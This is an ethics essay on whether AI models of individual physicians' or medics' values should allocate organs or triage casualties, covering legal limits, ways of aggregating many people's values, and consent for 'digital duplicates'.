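Thoma replies to the charge of paternalism that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully theirs. A hospital interferes in S's life if it overrides her known wishes about her own treatment, but it doesn't interfere in a physician's life in this way if it forbids the physician's model from counting a patient's drinking. The rule is therefore not paternalistic toward the physician, who might still have other good objections to it, for instance that it ignores evidence about survival.

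The argument from neutrality has a similar weakness. Dividing up decisions works well for matters such as religion, where each person can follow their own view. It doesn't work when two people need the same kidney, because letting the physician decide imposes the physician's view on both. Thoma describes another way to be neutral, by finding principles that people with different views could all accept. This suits allocation better, although such principles may be hard to find.

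Individual models would also make a patient's treatment depend on who was on shift. Suppose one physician favours younger patients and works on even dates, and a colleague favours patients who have waited longer and works on odd dates. A kidney that arrives on the 12th would go to a 30-year-old, but one that arrives on the 13th would go to a 70-year-old who has waited longer. The hospital couldn't give the losing patient any reason except the staff rota. Such cases might be common, since Boerstler and colleagues' models of different people disagreed fairly often, although some of that disagreement came from random error.

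Human physicians already produce this kind of variation, but a hospital with two models can run both on the same patients and see exactly where they disagree. Once the hospital knows that who gets an organ depends on the date, it is much harder to defend keeping the arrangement. If it wants patients like the 70-year-old to keep a 40% chance, it could hold a weighted lottery, announced in advance, that gives them that chance on every date.

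Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argue that the state should require all self-driving cars to minimise total deaths. If owners can choose their cars' ethics settings, some will choose to protect their passengers regardless of the harm to others. Owners who had been willing to minimise total deaths would then see others taking advantage of them and would switch too, leaving everyone at greater risk than if all cars minimised total deaths. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites survey evidence of this temptation. People tend to agree that everyone would be better off if cars minimised deaths, but they have a personal incentive to ride in one that protects them.

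Medics who favour their own side could create the same problem. Suppose two allied armies treat each other's wounded, and at each army's medical posts there are 100 cases in which one of its own soldiers and one allied soldier need the same surgeon. In each case, one soldier will die without immediate surgery and the other can safely wait. The ally is the urgent case half the time. If both armies treat the most urgent cases first, nobody dies. If both treat their own soldiers first, each army loses 50 soldiers at the other's posts, and in return 50 of its soldiers who could have waited get treated sooner. Each army gains a little by favouring its own, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up far worse off than if neither had.

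This argument works only where everyone would be better off if they all gave up their preferred settings. It covers favouring one's own unit, but not counting a casualty's blame, because a medic who believes that careless people should wait longer gains nothing, by their own standards, from an agreement to ignore carelessness. It doesn't cover the rescue example either, because one machine's choice doesn't affect what happens to another. Thoma therefore doesn't expect cautious users to welcome a risk-neutral setting the way they might welcome a rule that solved a shared problem.

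Bracanović rejects mandatory settings as well as personal ones, and would give cars no rules for choosing between lives. He argues that a mandatory setting replaces people's moral judgement with the state's and uses those it sacrifices merely as a means of saving others. In his view, a majority vote wouldn't make this right. A German government commission on automated driving raised similar objections, holding that one human life must not be "offset" against another.

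A transplant network can't follow this advice completely, because someone has to get the kidney. The nearest equivalent would be a lottery or a simple queue. His objection to using people is also weaker here. If a car kills one person to save three others, that person would have been safe had the car done nothing. A patient who doesn't get a kidney loses the chance of that organ, but is otherwise in no more danger because someone else received it.

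### Limits on anyone's values

Some reasons for choosing one person over another are prohibited, no matter who holds them or how accurately a model reproduces them. The clearest example is in the law of war, where the *1949 Geneva Convention I* (Centre for International Law, 1949) protects wounded and sick members of armed forces on land. Under Article 12, "only urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one casualty before another. The article also prohibits any adverse distinction based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria.

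Two of the attributes in the American and British triage trials, merit focus and affiliation focus, conflict with this rule, because neither blame nor a casualty's side or unit is a medical reason. If casualty A in the earlier grenade example had the more urgent injuries, Article 12 would require the medic to treat A first, even though A had caused the explosion. In the example, the injuries were equally serious, so the medic couldn't choose on medical grounds. Read strictly, the article still doesn't allow the medic to choose by blame or unit. The medic could treat whoever was nearer or toss a coin.

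The conflict is even clearer in the system described by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, which put a soldier from the medic's unit before a wounded enemy. A medic may sincerely have that preference, and the system may have represented it perfectly, but a medic who acted on it would be distinguishing between patients by nationality. Researchers can lawfully measure such preferences in simulations, and the results may help an army find and correct them. The problem would arise if a deployed delegate acted on them.

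Article 7 says that the wounded and sick can't give up their rights under the Convention, so a unit whose members had all agreed to treat each other first would still have to follow Article 12. Giving the decision to software wouldn't remove that obligation either, because the duty of care falls on the side that has the wounded in its power.

Article 12 applies to wars between states. For civil wars, Article 3 requires both sides to care for the wounded and prohibits distinctions by race, religion, sex, wealth and similar criteria, but it doesn't mention the order of treatment. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, under *Wounded and sick persons*, cites a later treaty for civil wars, Additional Protocol II, which allows distinctions among the wounded only on medical grounds. It also cites this as a rule of customary law, which can bind states that haven't signed the treaty. The ICRC,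 the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, gives the same general principle.

Some people argue that loyalty should count. American medics have explained why they want to treat fellow soldiers first by saying, "Because he's our brother." In *Caring for Compatriots*, Gross (2015) considers this wish always morally understandable, and argues that military necessity and comradeship sometimes give solid moral grounds for acting on it, however severe the wounds on either side. But he holds that medics must still respect fundamental moral norms and help foreigners and enemies in emergencies.

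Armies have also favoured their own soldiers through official policy. Gross, in *Saving Life, Limb, and Eyesight*, describes rules under which Coalition hospitals admitted severely injured Iraqis and Afghans only if a bed was free and Coalition fire had caused the injury. He says requiring a free bed contradicts impartial care based on need, and examines whether special duties to comrades could justify the requirement. *How Should Access to Military Health Care Facilities Be Controlled in Conflict?* (Bricknell, Whetham and colleagues, 2022) discusses how a military hospital should balance its duties under the Geneva Conventions against its task of supporting the mission.

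These rules concern admission to a hospital. A triage system decides the order of treatment among casualties already there, which Article 12 explicitly covers. Even someone who accepts Gross's argument from comradeship has little reason to let each medic's model decide how much loyalty counts. Lawyers and allies can challenge an admission policy because it is at least public and the same for everyone, whereas a preference inside one medic's profile would be much harder to find.

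National laws governing civilian hospitals commonly prohibit discrimination by race, sex or religion. Rules on age vary more. Age counts under SCOT's policy, for example, but only in the ways the policy specifies. A physician's model that added its own penalty for being 70 would change a published rule without anyone's approval.

Leaving a forbidden fact out of a model isn't enough to comply with such laws. A triage system that has no record of a casualty's nationality might still record what language the casualty speaks, and a model fitted to a biased medic's choices could learn to use the language instead. An army could check for this by testing the system on pairs of casualties who have the same injuries but speak different languages, to see whether its choices change.

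### Blame and social worth

According to *Caring for Compatriots*, medical ethics traditionally requires doctors to treat patients on the basis of medical need alone. Under this rule, doctors can't consider a patient's usefulness to society or blame for the illness. Kidney policies also consider waiting time and expected survival, but these criteria are still far from judgements about who deserves to live.

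Public opinion often differs from physicians' professional standards. In Freedman and colleagues' first survey, health behaviours such as diet and drug use were among the factors participants most often wanted to count. Some questions in Boerstler and colleagues' studies mentioned how many hours a patient could work after the transplant. A model fitted to such answers may faithfully reproduce considerations that a physician has a professional duty to exclude.

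People who want blame to count argue that someone who took care of their health shouldn't be passed over for a kidney in favor of someone who didn't. This argument has some force when the two patients are otherwise equal. But physicians are badly placed to judge how responsible a heavy drinker was, since addiction, poverty and family history all play a part. Patients who expect to be judged may also lie about their drinking, which makes them harder to treat safely. These practical objections would apply even if it were fair in principle to consider blame.

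A limit often has to apply to the reason for using a fact, not to the fact itself. It may be legitimate to consider heavy drinking because it predicts that a new kidney will fail, but not to punish the patient. The hospital could test a model on the former heavy drinker described earlier, who stopped ten years ago. If the model still penalises that patient when their outlook is the same as a lifelong light drinker's, its decisions reflect more than predicted survival.

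### Personal values within the role

The most defensible position is that a physician's or medic's personal values should count only where the law and the duties of the role leave a choice open. A medic isn't entitled to put friends first, for example, but no rule can specify how much danger to accept to reach one more casualty.

Of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues measured, this position excludes merit focus and affiliation focus as grounds for deciding who comes first. The individual's values have a stronger claim on the other two, because good medics differ on how much risk to take with their own safety and on whether to keep searching for casualties or stay with those already found. These choices can still affect who survives, so an army may limit them too. For instance, it could forbid medics to leave a patient who will die without constant attention.

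A designer could build this into a delegate in stages. The system would first sort casualties into categories of medical urgency and treat the most urgent first. Within each category, it would compare casualties using only the facts that the rules permit, and it would consult the medic's profile last. In the grenade example, both casualties would be equally urgent and no permitted fact would separate them, so the system would use a neutral method such as a coin toss, whatever the medic's views on blame.

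The width of the categories determines how much the medic's values matter, so setting it is a moral decision as well as a medical one. If a category included everyone likely to die within six hours, the profile could place someone with five hours left ahead of someone with one. With narrow categories, the profile would rarely have any effect, but the system would need precise survival estimates that a medic may not be able to make under fire.

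In Freedman and colleagues' simulation, the scores only broke ties, yet they greatly changed some patients' chances of a match. A hospital that uses a physician's values only in close cases still has to justify what happens in those cases, because a patient who keeps losing ties may get no kidney.

The rescue example also falls within the permitted range. Article 12 requires medical reasons for treating one casualty first, but it leaves open whether a medic should prefer a sure rescue to an even chance of saving three. A medic cut off from command and facing this choice once could reasonably follow their own attitude to risk. A transplant network faces thousands of choices and is responsible for the total, so it has good reason to set one attitude to risk for every hospital, provided the outcomes are largely independent and its estimates are sound. It could still let physicians depart from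 that policy for a particular patient if they record a medical reason.

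## Combining the values of many people

A transplant network that sets one policy for all its hospitals needs a source for the values behind that policy. If no single physician's view of age or drinking has the authority to decide between two strangers, the network could draw on many people, such as its physicians, its patients or the public. Freedman and colleagues did this the simplest way, by fitting one model to everyone's pooled answers. A network can also model each person separately and combine the models, by averaging them into one or by letting each model vote on every case.

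### Averaging and voting

Suppose a network has models of three physicians, Khan, Lopez and Meyer. Three patients need the same kidney, and each model scores them from 0 to 10:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's model | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Lopez's model | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Meyer's model | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 3.7 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Patient B has the highest average and gets the kidney. If the models vote on each pair of patients instead, A beats B by two votes to one and beats C by the same margin, so A gets the kidney. Khan and Lopez slightly prefer A to B, while Meyer strongly prefers B. The results differ because only averaging takes the strength of these preferences into account.

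Now suppose Lopez's model gives C a score of 6 instead of 3. Khan and Lopez still prefer A to B, Khan and Meyer prefer B to C, and Lopez and Meyer now prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each physician's ranking is consistent. If the system compares two patients and then compares the winner with the third, the third patient always wins, so the order of the files decides who gets the kidney, whereas averaging the scores still picks B.

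But averaging assumes that a 9 from Meyer means the same as a 9 from Khan. In a fitted model, extreme scores partly reflect how consistently someone answers, so a consistent physician would have more influence than one who wavers, even if both care equally. The network could rescale each physician's scores to run from 0 to 10, and B would still win here. That would treat the physicians as caring equally about the choice, which may be fair, but the network can't confirm from their answers that they do.

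Averaging also has a practical advantage when the models are linear, because averaging people's scores gives the same result as averaging their weights:

average score = (average β₁)x₁ + (average β₂)x₂ + …

The network can therefore publish one short list of weights. With voting, it has to keep every model, run them all on each case, and tell the patient who loses that, for example, 51 of 100 models ranked someone else higher.

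### Moral Machine answers as votes

The largest attempt to combine many people's values used the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people. They fitted a linear model to each person's choices and averaged the weights into a single model of the whole group. In a new dilemma, the averaged model replaces a vote among all the individual models, because a car would have too little time to hold one.

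A session on the website has 13 dilemmas, and each person made 14 choices on average. That is very little data for fitting one person's weights, but much of the error should cancel out across more than a million people. The averaged model could therefore describe the group well even if most of the individual models are inaccurate.

Noothigattu and colleagues had no correct answers to test the group's choices against. They proposed aggregating people's opinions because there are no agreed principles that would supply such answers. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that Edmond Awad, who worked on both projects, had described the Moral Machine's purpose as purely descriptive. Researchers can legitimately reuse data for a new purpose, but a description of what people prefer is a reason to act only if there is a further argument for following their preferences. The visitors might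 also have answered differently if they had known that real cars would act on the result.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists setting priorities in kidney exchange and helping with court decisions as possible uses of this kind of system beyond cars.

### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a service that transports donated food. Its matching software has to balance efficiency against equity. For example, it could send a bakery's spare bread to a charity 10 minutes away, or to one 40 minutes away where people have less to eat. The people with a stake in the service built models of their own views, and the models then voted on their behalf.

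According to *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and taking part in the design improved procedural fairness (fairness in how decisions are made). Their confidence is encouraging, since someone who rejects a model of themselves has good reason to object when it votes for them. But it is weaker evidence than a test of whether each model makes the choices its participant would make, because people may feel attached to a model they helped build or fail to notice where it departs from their views.

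A food donation system can also make many small mistakes without ruining anyone, because a charity that misses one delivery may get the next, whereas a patient who misses out on a kidney may not live to receive another offer. The people who made the food donation models had a stake in the service, and that is the feature most worth copying. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no particular connection to the road users in its dilemmas.

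### How the American lung score got its weights

The composite score that ranks American lung candidates is the only one of the three cases in which a group's stated values helped shape a real organ allocation policy. The network calls this approach continuous distribution. Before 2023, the network sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, so a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank behind a much healthier one at 249. It now rates each candidate on several attributes, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results.

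To help set the weights, the network ran an exercise in 2020 using the analytic hierarchy process, a method that turns comparisons between pairs of criteria into weights. Participants said which of two attributes mattered more and by how much, from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance. Suppose someone rates access for children as twice as important as medical urgency, urgency as three times as important as efficient placement, and access for children as four times as important as efficient placement:

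| | Children | Urgency | Efficiency | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Urgency | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The answers conflict slightly, because the first two imply that access for children is six times as important as efficiency, not four. The method finds a compromise between them. Unlike in the kidney surveys, participants answer questions about criteria in general and never see a pair of patients.

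Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part and spent eight minutes on average. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% and patients 31%. The network's lung committee did the same exercise, and OPTN (2021) gives its final results. The table compares both sets of weights with the policy:

| Attribute | Community exercise | Committee's exercise | Policy from 2023 | After the 2026 change |
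|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant (urgency) | 18% | 29% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 19% | 13% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 18% | 17% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 31% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having once donated an organ | 11% | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement | 10% | 6% | 10% | 15% |

The community column counts six groups of participants equally, and its total is 98% because of rounding. The 2023 policy is closer to the community's weights than to the committee's own. To match the policy, about 12 of the 100 points would have to move in the community's weights, compared with 17 in the committee's.

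*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing to the network's board, explains that the committee relied on simulations as well as values. The simulations predicted the best overall survival when urgency and survival after transplant each had a weight of 25%, and little further benefit to children from a weight above 20%. With the final weights, simulated deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260. Miller and Alcorn also write that the community wanted about a quarter of the score for each kind of survival, but the figures in Alcorn's report are 18% and 19%. The exercise does support giving the two equal weight, a change from the old formula, which counted urgency twice as much.

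The committee departed most clearly from the community's preferences in the weight it gave to people who had once donated an organ. Miller and Alcorn put the community's preferred weight at around 12%, and the committee chose 5%. It reasoned that such donors very rarely need a lung, that the urgency score would already reflect any harm from the donation, and that a higher weight would take points from other attributes. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the network could cut all the other weights in proportion. Candidates who had never donated would then keep the same order among themselves, and the extra weight would affect only the few competing with a past donor.

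### What happened to the weights afterwards

In October 2025, HRSA linked the 2023 policy to a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence. On November 20, the network's board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency change that raised the weight on efficient placement from 10% to 15% and reduced the other weights in proportion. According to the board's minutes (OPTN, 2025), everyone on the lung committee was uncomfortable with changing the system then, partly because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling towards its earlier level. Nine committee members still supported this version if the board insisted on acting, and three abstained. In hurried modelling, the committee had linked placement weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list.

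Under the 2023 weights, the greatest possible advantage in placement could outweigh a gap of 40 points out of 100 in the urgency rating. With the five-point change, it can outweigh a gap of about 64. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* objected that the board had skipped the customary public comment, and expected the new score to take effect on May 7, 2026. It also complained that the change took points from biological disadvantages such as height and blood type. These did lose points, but less than one in total, because the board spread the reduction over the whole score. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* confirms that the change is in effect and invited comments on it afterwards. The change will lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently.

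Efficient placement was the only attribute on which the 2023 policy had matched the community exercise exactly. The board could reasonably say that people comparing criteria in 2020 could not have foreseen how often organisations would bypass the list. That is a reason to show people the new evidence and ask them again, and since the numbers were falling, there was probably time to do so.

The kidney version has gone no further. The federal pause took effect in July 2025. Minutes from that month record that one member of the kidney committee thought the work could continue alongside the effort to reduce out-of-sequence allocation (OPTN, 2025). In November, the committee still listed the project as paused. In February 2026, the network's executive committee discussed the lung change among its current priorities, but its summary doesn't mention the kidney score.

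### Whose answers count

The weights in the lung exercise depended heavily on who answered. When participants divided the old formula's points between urgency and survival after transplant, hospital professionals gave urgency 56% and the general public 36%. Staff of organ recovery organisations ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Alcorn warns the lung committee not to treat the exercise as a public opinion survey.

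Counting the six groups equally stops the hospital professionals from dominating, but it gives the smallest groups great influence for their size. About 86 participants were hospital professionals, while the four groups other than professionals and patients averaged about 12 members. A person in one of those four groups therefore counted roughly seven times as much as a hospital professional, and a few friends could have shifted a group's result. The network had asked people to pass the invitation on, which is a good way to reach patients but also makes it easier for friends to shift a result.

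Better sampling would help only after the network had decided whom the sample should represent. The general public pays for much of the system and might need it one day, patients have the most at stake, and professionals know how the criteria work in practice. Statistics can't settle how much each claim should count. The network can at least publish the results for each group separately, as Alcorn did, so that everyone can see which groups the final weights favour.

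An average can also hide disagreement within a group. When patients and hospital professionals compared urgency with survival after transplant, both groups gave extreme answers on each side, so their averages leaned only moderately either way. The resulting weight may be a sensible compromise, but few of the people who gave those answers hold the view it describes.

### Minorities who lose every time

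People in a minority can accept losing a vote more easily if they might win the next one. Suppose 70% of a network's physicians care only about waiting time and 30% care only about years of life gained. If the models vote on each case, the minority loses whenever the two criteria favour different patients, just as it would under a single policy set by the majority.

Averaging is better for the minority but still gives them less than their share. The averaged weights are 0.7 for waiting time and 0.3 for years gained, so the minority's choice wins only when its advantage in years is more than 7/3 times the other patient's advantage in waiting, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If gaps of every size are equally common, the minority wins 3/14 of the disputed cases, or 21%. A 10% minority would win under 6%. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer and colleagues, 2023) examines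 the kind of averaging Noothigattu and colleagues used, and finds in general that a minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputes.

The result gets worse if people answer strategically. The majority in this example could pretend to think that gaining more years counts slightly against a patient, with a weight of about −0.43. The average weight on years gained would then be 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is almost exactly zero, and the majority would win every dispute. The minority could exaggerate too, but the larger group can always cancel this out if the network limits how extreme anyone's weights can be. Feffer and colleagues find that wherever the contest settles into a stable pattern in which nobody gains by changing their answers, the majority wins every time. (They consider patterns in which each side gives fixed answers instead of choosing them at random.)

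Most people who spend eight minutes on a survey probably don't plan their answers like this. Professional bodies and patient groups might, once they knew the answers would set a real policy. Nobody could gain by misrepresenting their views if the network used a version of the weighted lottery described earlier, picking one person's model at random for each disputed case. The minority would then win 30% of disputes. But a patient could miss out on a kidney because the draw picked an eccentric model, so the network would first have to exclude models that use unacceptable criteria.

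### Popular preferences that are unjust

A large majority can sincerely hold an unfair preference. If most people gave some weight to how many hours a patient would work after a transplant, the combined model would rank many disabled patients below others who had waited no longer and would benefit no more. A larger sample would only measure the unfair preference more precisely. Averages can also carry forward old injustices in a less obvious way, because people who have had poor care all their lives may expect little and ask for little, and a survey would record this as a preference.

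Defenders of aggregation can reply that a network can exclude forbidden criteria before it combines people's values, since no majority can override the legal and professional limits described earlier. This handles the clearest cases, but someone still has to judge criteria that are lawful but questionable, such as how many dependants a patient has. Defenders can also point out that experts have prejudices too, and that a published list of weights is easier to challenge than a committee's habits.

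Another reply is to change the survey question. People can distinguish what they would like from what they think is fair, as when someone without children supports spending on sick children over a service they would use themselves. A survey that asks which rule would be fair to everyone on the list should therefore produce fewer selfish answers than one that asks whom the participant would choose, though it won't remove sincere prejudice.

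The better test is whether the people who lose under a rule could accept it. A 70-year-old can accept that children come first, because the same rule would have protected them when they were young. A patient whose disability prevents them from working has no similar reason to accept a rule about working hours. On this view, a weight's popularity is evidence that people may be able to agree on a rule, but the network still has to find out whether the people who lose under it have a good objection.

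### Arguing before counting

A survey counts the opinions people already have, or ones they form while answering. *Preference Construction* (2008), a law article, argues that people's preferences depend on the method used to elicit them, and notes that deliberating groups such as juries can reach different results from people thinking alone. If so, neither a survey nor a discussion uncovers a fixed set of public values, and a network has to decide which process gives it better reasons to act.

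The lung exercise suggests that a count leaves out objections to the question itself. In written comments, some participants said that one year was too short a period over which to judge survival after a transplant, an objection they could not have expressed with a rating from 1 to 9. The committee later extended the period to five years, partly for this reason. Another participant complained that the comparison between urgency and survival "shouldn't be framed as an either-or", because what mattered was how much longer a transplant would let someone live.

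The ratings have a related weakness. The importance of an attribute depends on the range it covers, and people who compare "urgency" with "efficiency" in general may have very different ranges in mind. When analysts worked out the weights implied by the old lung policy, distance had a weight of 81%, but only because they compared a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, its weight was much lower, though still the largest of any factor. Participants will give more useful answers if they can ask what range is meant.

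Suppose the network instead recruited 30 citizens by lottery, including some who have needed a transplant. They would spend a weekend questioning physicians, patients and donors' families, and debating which criteria they could defend to someone who didn't get an organ. Each would then privately answer questions comparing pairs of patients, and the network would model and combine the answers. The panel could learn that past donors rarely need lungs, reject a criterion altogether, or distinguish between using drinking to predict how long a kidney will last and using it to assign blame.

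A panel has its own faults. Confident or high-status members can sway the others, and collecting final answers privately only partly corrects this. Thirty people are also a small sample. If the public divides 60–40, the less popular view has about a one in ten chance of holding a majority on the panel before discussion begins. A weekend with transplant physicians is partly meant to change how members think, but they may then no longer think like the people they were chosen to represent.

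The network could check for these faults by surveying a few thousand people with the panel's questions and comparing their weights with the panel's. The panel would have to explain any differences. A good explanation would be that the panel knew a fact the public didn't. The network could test this by telling some of the respondents that fact and seeing whether their answers moved towards the panel's. If they didn't, one persuasive panel member might have caused the difference.

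The lung committee worked in the opposite order, counting answers first and arguing afterwards. It published reasons for its main departures from the count, such as the weight for past donors, so outsiders can check them. But the 196 participants whose answers were counted took no part in the argument, so they had no chance to hear the committee's reasons and change their minds. In a panel that argues first, the members hear the objections before they give the answers that set the weights. If they still disagree, the network shouldn't average their views without saying so. It could publish the range of views alongside the combined weights and use a lottery for patients whose order depends on which member's view it follows.

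## Who has to consent, and to what

A physician who signs a consent form and then chooses between fictional patients has agreed to answer questions, and perhaps to nothing else. The hospital might treat the form as permission to build a model of the physician's values, and later to let that model allocate kidneys. The form gives neither permission, and the patients who need the kidneys haven't agreed to the model's use.

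A physician can consent to being modelled without consenting to have the model decide in their place. For example, they might welcome a model that reveals their habits but refuse to let it choose even one patient. Consent to being subject to the model's decision is separate from both, and only the patients can give it. S could have given all three consents herself before she fell ill, because the model would have predicted her wishes about her own treatment.

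### What the modelled person has to know

Philosophers discuss this problem as one of "digital duplicates", AI systems that reproduce part of a real person, such as their voice, writing style or judgement. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* sets out five conditions that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed in 2024 for using them. The person must consent, the duplicate must do some good, other people must know they are dealing with a duplicate, someone must take steps to limit harm, and the situation must not call for the real person. Danaher and Nyholm want consent to be informed and continuing, so a new use needs new consent.

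A physician who lets a model handle kidney offers at night hasn't agreed to let it handle livers, or to let the company that built it sell copies to other hospitals. This fits with what Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, that duplicates should be treated as tools for particular contexts instead of general-purpose technology.

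The physician also needs to know where the model makes mistakes. In an earlier example, a model scored 91% overall but only 60% on contested questions. A hospital that quoted only the 91% would mislead the physician. Before the hospital starts using the model, the physician should also see a list of facts the model doesn't use, such as time on dialysis, and the model's choices in a few dozen difficult cases.

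The person also has to agree to which version of them the model represents. Earp and colleagues want their patient predictor to follow a patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen differently. They wouldn't rule out intravenous drugs just because a morbid fear of needles had stopped the patient from accepting them. Some patients would be grateful, while others would insist that their refusal should stand whatever caused it. A patient who is asked in advance can say which they prefer.

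Consent should also expire, since people's values and medical facts both change. A hospital could set an expiry date and retest the model before renewing consent. If the model matched the physician on 43 of 50 contested questions at first but only 33 of 50 a year later, a drop that large would rarely happen by chance. The hospital should then stop using the model until the physician corrects it or approves a new one.

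A physician's withdrawal should take effect from the next case, with a fallback ready so that no patient loses an organ. If physicians could withdraw after seeing which patients were competing, they could use withdrawal to block a result they disliked. The network can remove a physician's influence from a model that averages linear weights by recalculating the average without that physician, but a language model trained on everyone's answers has no separate part to delete, so the network may have to train it again.

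### Employees, former employees and the dead

In an example from Keswani and colleagues, a hospital requires a physician to let an AI allocate kidneys on the physician's behalf. This is a hard case for consent. If the physician would lose their job by refusing, their signature is very weak evidence that they agree. The hospital could reply that employers don't need consent for every instruction, and that it already makes physicians follow protocols they dislike.

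That reply is right about protocols, but it doesn't justify compulsory modelling. A hospital with the authority to impose an allocation policy can impose it in its own name. It needs a model of the physician only if it wants to act on the physician's values or present the choice as the physician's, and in that case the physician should be free to refuse. Consent means much more if clinicians who refuse keep their shifts, pay and prospects.

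Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* sorts digital duplicates by whether the person is alive or dead and whether they consented. When a duplicate makes decisions in a person's place, it also matters whether that person still holds the job. A physician's authority over kidney offers ends when they leave the hospital. Even if they agree to the model's continued use, the hospital can no longer claim that the model stands in for a member of staff.

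A physician who has died can no longer correct a model of their values or withdraw consent to its use. Suppose a physician agreed to five years of use and died after one. The remaining four years would be within the agreement, but if a new drug greatly improved the outlook for older patients in the second year, nobody could know whether the physician would have changed their mind about age. The hospital should therefore retire the model, or openly adopt its weights as a policy and defend them on their merits. A patient predictor is different because people want it for the time when they can no longer speak for themselves. Their consent has to remain valid after they lose the ability to withdraw it, which is a good reason to obtain it carefully.

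A living physician can also change their mind about the values in the model without objecting to being modelled. If they no longer think age should count, the hospital still has their permission to use the model, but doing so would attribute to them a view they have given up.

### Using records without asking

A hospital with ten years of a physician's decisions on file may be able to build a model from them without asking the physician anything. The physician knew about the records but not about this use. The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that a proposed reform would weaken this rule by treating further use for research as compatible and widening the definition of research. Even where reuse is lawful, permission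 to study how physicians decide does not cover using a model of one physician to make decisions.

Consent is harder to establish for incapacitated patients, because nobody can ask them any more. Earp and colleagues would ideally obtain permission while the patient still has capacity, and would respect a refusal to let the model use social media. If the patient gave no prior permission, they suggest asking a surrogate or using only public material, such as blog posts. They also want explicit consent, from the patient or a surrogate, for each type of data. Running the model on the hospital's own computers would keep the data from outside companies, but it wouldn't show whether the patient had agreed to the data being used.

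Public material is easier to obtain, but someone who posts a complaint about hospitals isn't agreeing to let it influence whether they receive life support. Private messages also contain other people's words. If Alice's friend wrote to her about his own illness, her permission covers only her side of the conversation.

One response is to presume consent unless a patient has objected. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the arguments for and against predictors in 16 publications. It also describes a survey in which Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor included in the decision if a car accident left them incapacitated. Of the respondents, 78.9% were in favour and 15.2% against.

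These figures give some support to presumed consent. Presuming consent would go against the wishes of about 15 people in 100, compared with about 79 for presuming refusal. If nothing else is known about the patient, presuming consent is the better default unless using a predictor on someone who objects is more than five times as bad as denying it to someone who wants it. But respondents supported including a predictor, which doesn't mean they would let it decide, and a patient who wants one might still object to having their private messages searched.

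Some of the reasons in the review support presuming consent better than others. Patients may well want more accurate predictions and less strain on their families. Lower costs mainly benefit the hospital, so they are weak evidence of what a patient would have agreed to. Refolo and colleagues also found concerns about privacy, unstable preferences and patients' views on how others should decide for them. A woman who wanted her daughter to make the decision might object to a predictor even if it was right about the treatment.

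On balance, presumed consent is reasonable for a predictor that only advises, uses ordinary medical and demographic data, and is easy to refuse in advance. It is much harder to justify if the predictor uses private messages or decides alone. The hospital has no good reason to presume the physician's consent, because it can ask the physician.

### Why the physician can't consent for the patients

Suppose the physician has given full consent and can withdraw it at any time. The system then doesn't wrong the physician, but it may still wrong the patients. The argument runs as follows:

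1. Each patient has a claim that whoever allocates the kidney is entitled to do so, and does so on grounds they are entitled to use.
2. Consent can waive a claim only if it comes from the person who holds the claim, or from someone that person has authorised to waive it.
3. The patients hold these claims and haven't authorised the physician to waive them.
4. So the physician's consent doesn't waive the patients' claims, and it can't by itself entitle the system to choose between them.

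People seem to have a claim about who decides as well as about the result. This is the premise most open to doubt, because neither patient owns the kidney and perhaps they are owed only a fair result. But if the hospital sold the right to choose to a stranger, who happened to pick the same patient as the official policy would have, the other patient could still object that the stranger should not have been the one to choose.

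Patients often tell doctors to do what they think best, but this normally authorises decisions only about their own treatment. A physician choosing between two patients can't represent both, because whatever helps one harms the other.

Another objection is that the argument would also rule out the physician, since the patients never consented to the physician's choosing either. But the argument doesn't say that only consent can give someone authority. The physician's authority over the patients comes from the hospital and the transplant system, not from the physician's willingness to choose. A physician who can't make a shift may ask a qualified colleague to cover, but only because the hospital allows it, and couldn't send a neighbour instead, however similar their values were.

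Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions require consent from the person the duplicate represents, but they protect other people mainly through transparency and limits on harm. If nothing about the choice required the physician to make it in person, a model of a willing physician could satisfy all five even though neither patient had agreed to it and nobody with authority had approved it. For allocation, there needs to be a further condition about authority over the people affected.

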